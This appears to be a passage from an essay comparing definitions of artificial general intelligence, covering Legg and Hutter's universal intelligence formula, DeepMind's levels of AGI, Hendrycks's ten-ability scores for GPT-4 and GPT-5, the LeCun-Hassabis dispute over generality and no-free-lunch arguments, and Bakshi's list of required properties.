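Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a much more abstract definition in 2007. They imagine an agent in an environment, which is any computer program that takes in the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. The agent's intelligence is the total reward it can expect, added up over all environments, with simple environments counting for more:

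Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. An agent that does well only in the first therefore scores about a thousand times as high as one that does equally well only in the second.

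The formula needs no human standard and covers fields nobody has thought of. But nobody can calculate it, because no procedure finds the shortest program for everything. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If another language had an 8-bit program for the second environment, the two agents would swap ranks. Jan Leike and Hutter later proved that an agent's score depends entirely on the choice of language. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe have designed a related, practical measure that generates interactive environments and allows for agents that work at different speeds, but they also have to decide which environments count as simple.

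### Levels and lists of abilities

Most people who ask whether AGI has arrived want to compare machines with humans. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at DeepMind, makes this comparison on two dimensions: how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | At least as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
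| Competent | Better than half of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| Expert | Better than 90 percent | Image generators | None |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 percent | AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaZero | None |

Separating how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do clears up some confusion. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser uses the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were general by comparison, though they could hardly hold a conversation. But a general system has to reach a given level on most tasks, so someone must still decide which tasks to count and how many make "most".

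*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities, taken from the psychological theory behind many modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
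| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total of 57 includes a zero for memory storage. A later model could reach 90 and still store nothing, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare such a model to a person with amnesia. Henry Molaison's case shows why this matters. After brain surgery in 1953, he could hardly form new memories, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. He could reason about what was in front of him, but he could not have trained as a lawyer.

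Fares Fourati therefore proposed averages that lower the result when scores are uneven. One of them, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero. That seems too harsh, since a deaf person would also score zero. The choice of average reflects a judgment about which abilities can make up for one another, and we can't derive that judgment from the scores alone.

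### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the word "general" is a mistake. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they cannot keep enough lines of play in memory. Demis Hassabis replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would be best at everything (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis considers brains general because they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

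LeCun answered with a count. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns to the brain, or about 10^301,030. A visual task such as "is there a cat?" assigns a yes or a no to every pattern, so there are

2^(10^301,030)

possible tasks. A brain has about 10^14 connections. At 32 bits for each, 3.2 × 10^15 bits would describe all of them, so brains can carry out at most

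2^(3.2 × 10^15)

different tasks, which is a vanishingly small share of the total.

The arithmetic is right, but almost all the tasks it counts are lists of random answers. Fewer than one in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than the complete list. The list has 10^301,030 entries, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write down such a task, set it or mark the answers. Even a computer with a billion times the brain's storage could do only a vanishingly small share of the tasks. Every possible machine is ridiculously specialised by this count, so the count cannot show that people are more specialised than something else might be.

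A similar assumption limits the no free lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in the 1990s and which has a counterpart for learning. Suppose a box has three buttons, each of which always lights either a red lamp or a green one. There are eight possible boxes. A player presses two buttons, sees red both times and has to predict the third. Two of the eight boxes fit what she has seen, and they differ only in the color the third button lights, so either guess is right for one of them. Averaged over all eight boxes, every way of guessing is right half the time.

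This holds only if all eight boxes are equally likely. In a world where most boxes have three lamps of the same colour, "red again" is the better rule. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem in the same way, by giving simple environments more weight. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. For him, a general system specialises in something as broad as the regularities of the actual world.

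LeCun had used a better example some years before the dispute. Suppose a device scrambled the million fibres of a newborn's optic nerve, always in the same way. The signals would contain the same information as before, and a list of where each fibre went would take only about 2.3 megabytes, so this task has plenty of structure and a short description. Yet the child would probably never see well, because the visual cortex mainly connects cells that respond to neighbouring points. A simple artificial network that connects every unit to every pixel would learn scrambled pictures as easily as ordinary ones. In this respect, people are specialised in a way that a different learner need not be.

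Even so, a group of scientists could solve the scrambled-picture problem with a computer. Neighbouring points in an ordinary picture tend to have similar brightness, so the scientists could work out which fibres belong next to each other by measuring which signals rise and fall together. People could thus solve a problem that their own visual systems could not, by understanding it and building a tool. Hassabis admires something similar in the invention of chess and aircraft.

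LeCun conceded that a trained person with endless pens and paper can compute anything, but objected that this is horribly inefficient for most problems. He also called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary. He seems right about the word "general", but efficiency is a real issue, and computational universality does not guarantee it.

### Adaptability instead of generality

In 2026 LeCun and researchers from Columbia University, New York University and the company Distyl proposed dropping the term AGI. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, they argue that definitions based on true generality conflict with the no free lunch theorem, while definitions based on human abilities are not general. They define Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence as a system that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people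 do, and can also do tasks that people cannot. They would judge it by how quickly and reliably it learns new skills, and they welcome specialised skills as the product of that learning.

This definition is close to Chollet's, and it has some of the problems its proponents find in others. "Anything important" needs a list of important things, just as DeepMind's levels need a list of tasks, and human performance is still the standard. The no-free-lunch argument works only against a definition that gives equal weight to structureless problems, and hardly anybody proposes such a definition.

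They do not expect language models to become such systems, because they think errors accumulate exponentially as a model's output gets longer. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of ruining the result, a 500-step argument would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. But a model that notices its mistakes can correct them. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which Faisal mentions, suggests that accumulating errors are not a fundamental barrier.

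Others keep the term but disagree about what is missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because predicting text requires knowledge of nearly everything people write about. He suggests that language is “AGI-complete”, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. He does not think this is true of people, and the aphasia patients who could still calculate are evidence for that view.

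Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and still lacks a creative spark. He also considers human-level intelligence an arbitrary point on the scale. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to the amount of data and computing that current models need. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason better. Deutsch's standard is the ability to create new explanations. He thinks no test of outputs can establish this ability, because a tester cannot specify in advance what a new explanation will be.

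### Definitions that presuppose a simple core

Most of these definitions describe what a system does and leave open how it does it. Asking whether a fixed ensemble of specialists, all supplied by its designers, could satisfy them helps show what they assume.

| Definition | Could a fixed ensemble qualify? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | Yes, if it had enough specialists |
| DeepMind's levels | On most tasks, though the tasks include learning new skills |
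| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities | Mostly, though it would need to store new memories |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Yes, to any desired accuracy |
| Chollet and ARC Prize: efficient learning of any human skill | Only if designers had anticipated every skill |
| LeCun and colleagues' adaptability | No |
| Bach: compact, and learns from little | No |
| Deutsch: creating explanations | No |

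The entry for Legg and Hutter is the most surprising, since their formula covers infinitely many environments. The weights of all the environments add up to no more than 1, so for any margin of error, however small, some finite list of environments contains all the weight except that margin. An ensemble with a specialist for each environment on the list, and the best possible way of deciding which one to use, would score within that margin of the highest score any agent could get. Even the most sweeping definition of intelligence therefore does not logically require a simple core, though the list might be far too long for anyone to build such an ensemble in practice.

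Chollet's and LeCun's definitions emphasise learning, and an adaptable learner can satisfy both without using a single process for all its thinking. Bach's definition comes closer to requiring a short description, because he expects a truly intelligent system to be small. Only Deutsch's definition explicitly requires a single capacity, though MIRI's suggests one by defining general intelligence as whatever lets brains do astrophysics. Adopting Deutsch's definition settles the necessity claim by definition, while adopting OpenAI's makes it very hard for the claim to be true.

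### What any general intelligence would need

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) lists 23 properties that a general intelligence must have and examines six closely: connecting symbols to the world, reasoning about causes, having a body, passing on culture, taking part in institutions, and understanding other agents' incentives. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, includes a property only if a system without it would fail in some sizeable class of fields and if at least two independent disciplines support it.

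The first property shows how this works. A Chinese dictionary written in Chinese defines each word with other Chinese words, so a reader who knows no Chinese could study it forever without learning what any word refers to. Bakshi, following the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, thinks language models are in much the same position. He adds that an agent whose words do not refer to the shared world could not be a witness, make a contract, or support the coordination that markets need.

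Bakshi's central claim is that the properties belong to different levels of description, such as computing, biology and law, and that none reduces to another. He takes this idea from Fodor's work on the special sciences. For example, coins, banknotes and bank entries have nothing physical in common, so no law of physics could replace the economist's laws about money. From this, Bakshi infers that no single advance in AI design can produce AGI.

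Economics cannot be reduced to computer science, but this does not rule out one way of learning that produces both causal reasoning and skill at negotiation. Fodor also accepted that every economic event is a physical event, so one physical change can have effects at several levels at once. The printing press, for example, changed trade, law and religion, though nobody can reduce these to one another. Experiments are needed to find out whether one way of learning could produce both abilities.

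Bakshi's test of necessity is also easy to pass. He defines general intelligence as the capacity to gain competence in any field, so an ability that matters in one large group of fields counts as necessary. Understanding incentives qualifies, for instance, because an agent without it would negotiate badly. The result may just be a list of useful abilities. Other entries look more like facts about people than requirements for general intelligence. Bakshi contrasts a persistent individual with a system that one can copy and reset, but it is hard to think of a field that a copy could not learn.

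He admits that humans are the only known example and calls 17 of the 23 properties candidates that need further study. If the list is right, one capacity would not be enough for general intelligence. The necessity claim could still be true, because an AGI might need a general way of learning along with everything else on the list.

Mathematical results support two weaker requirements. The no free lunch theorem implies that a learner can do better than chance only if it favours some possibilities over others and those possibilities are the right ones for its environment. Jonathan Richens and colleagues at DeepMind proved in 2025 that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their proof includes a procedure for recovering that model by having the agent choose between suitable goals and inferring from its choices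 the probability it assigns to each outcome. Their theorem assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely, which is true of few real situations.

Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 fits the second requirement well. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit models of this kind, saw this as vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), though he doubts that the ability is robust outside such tests. But the theorem requires only that the agent's choices reflect an accurate model. An ensemble could meet that requirement with a thousand separate models of different parts of the world, provided it used the right one for each situation.
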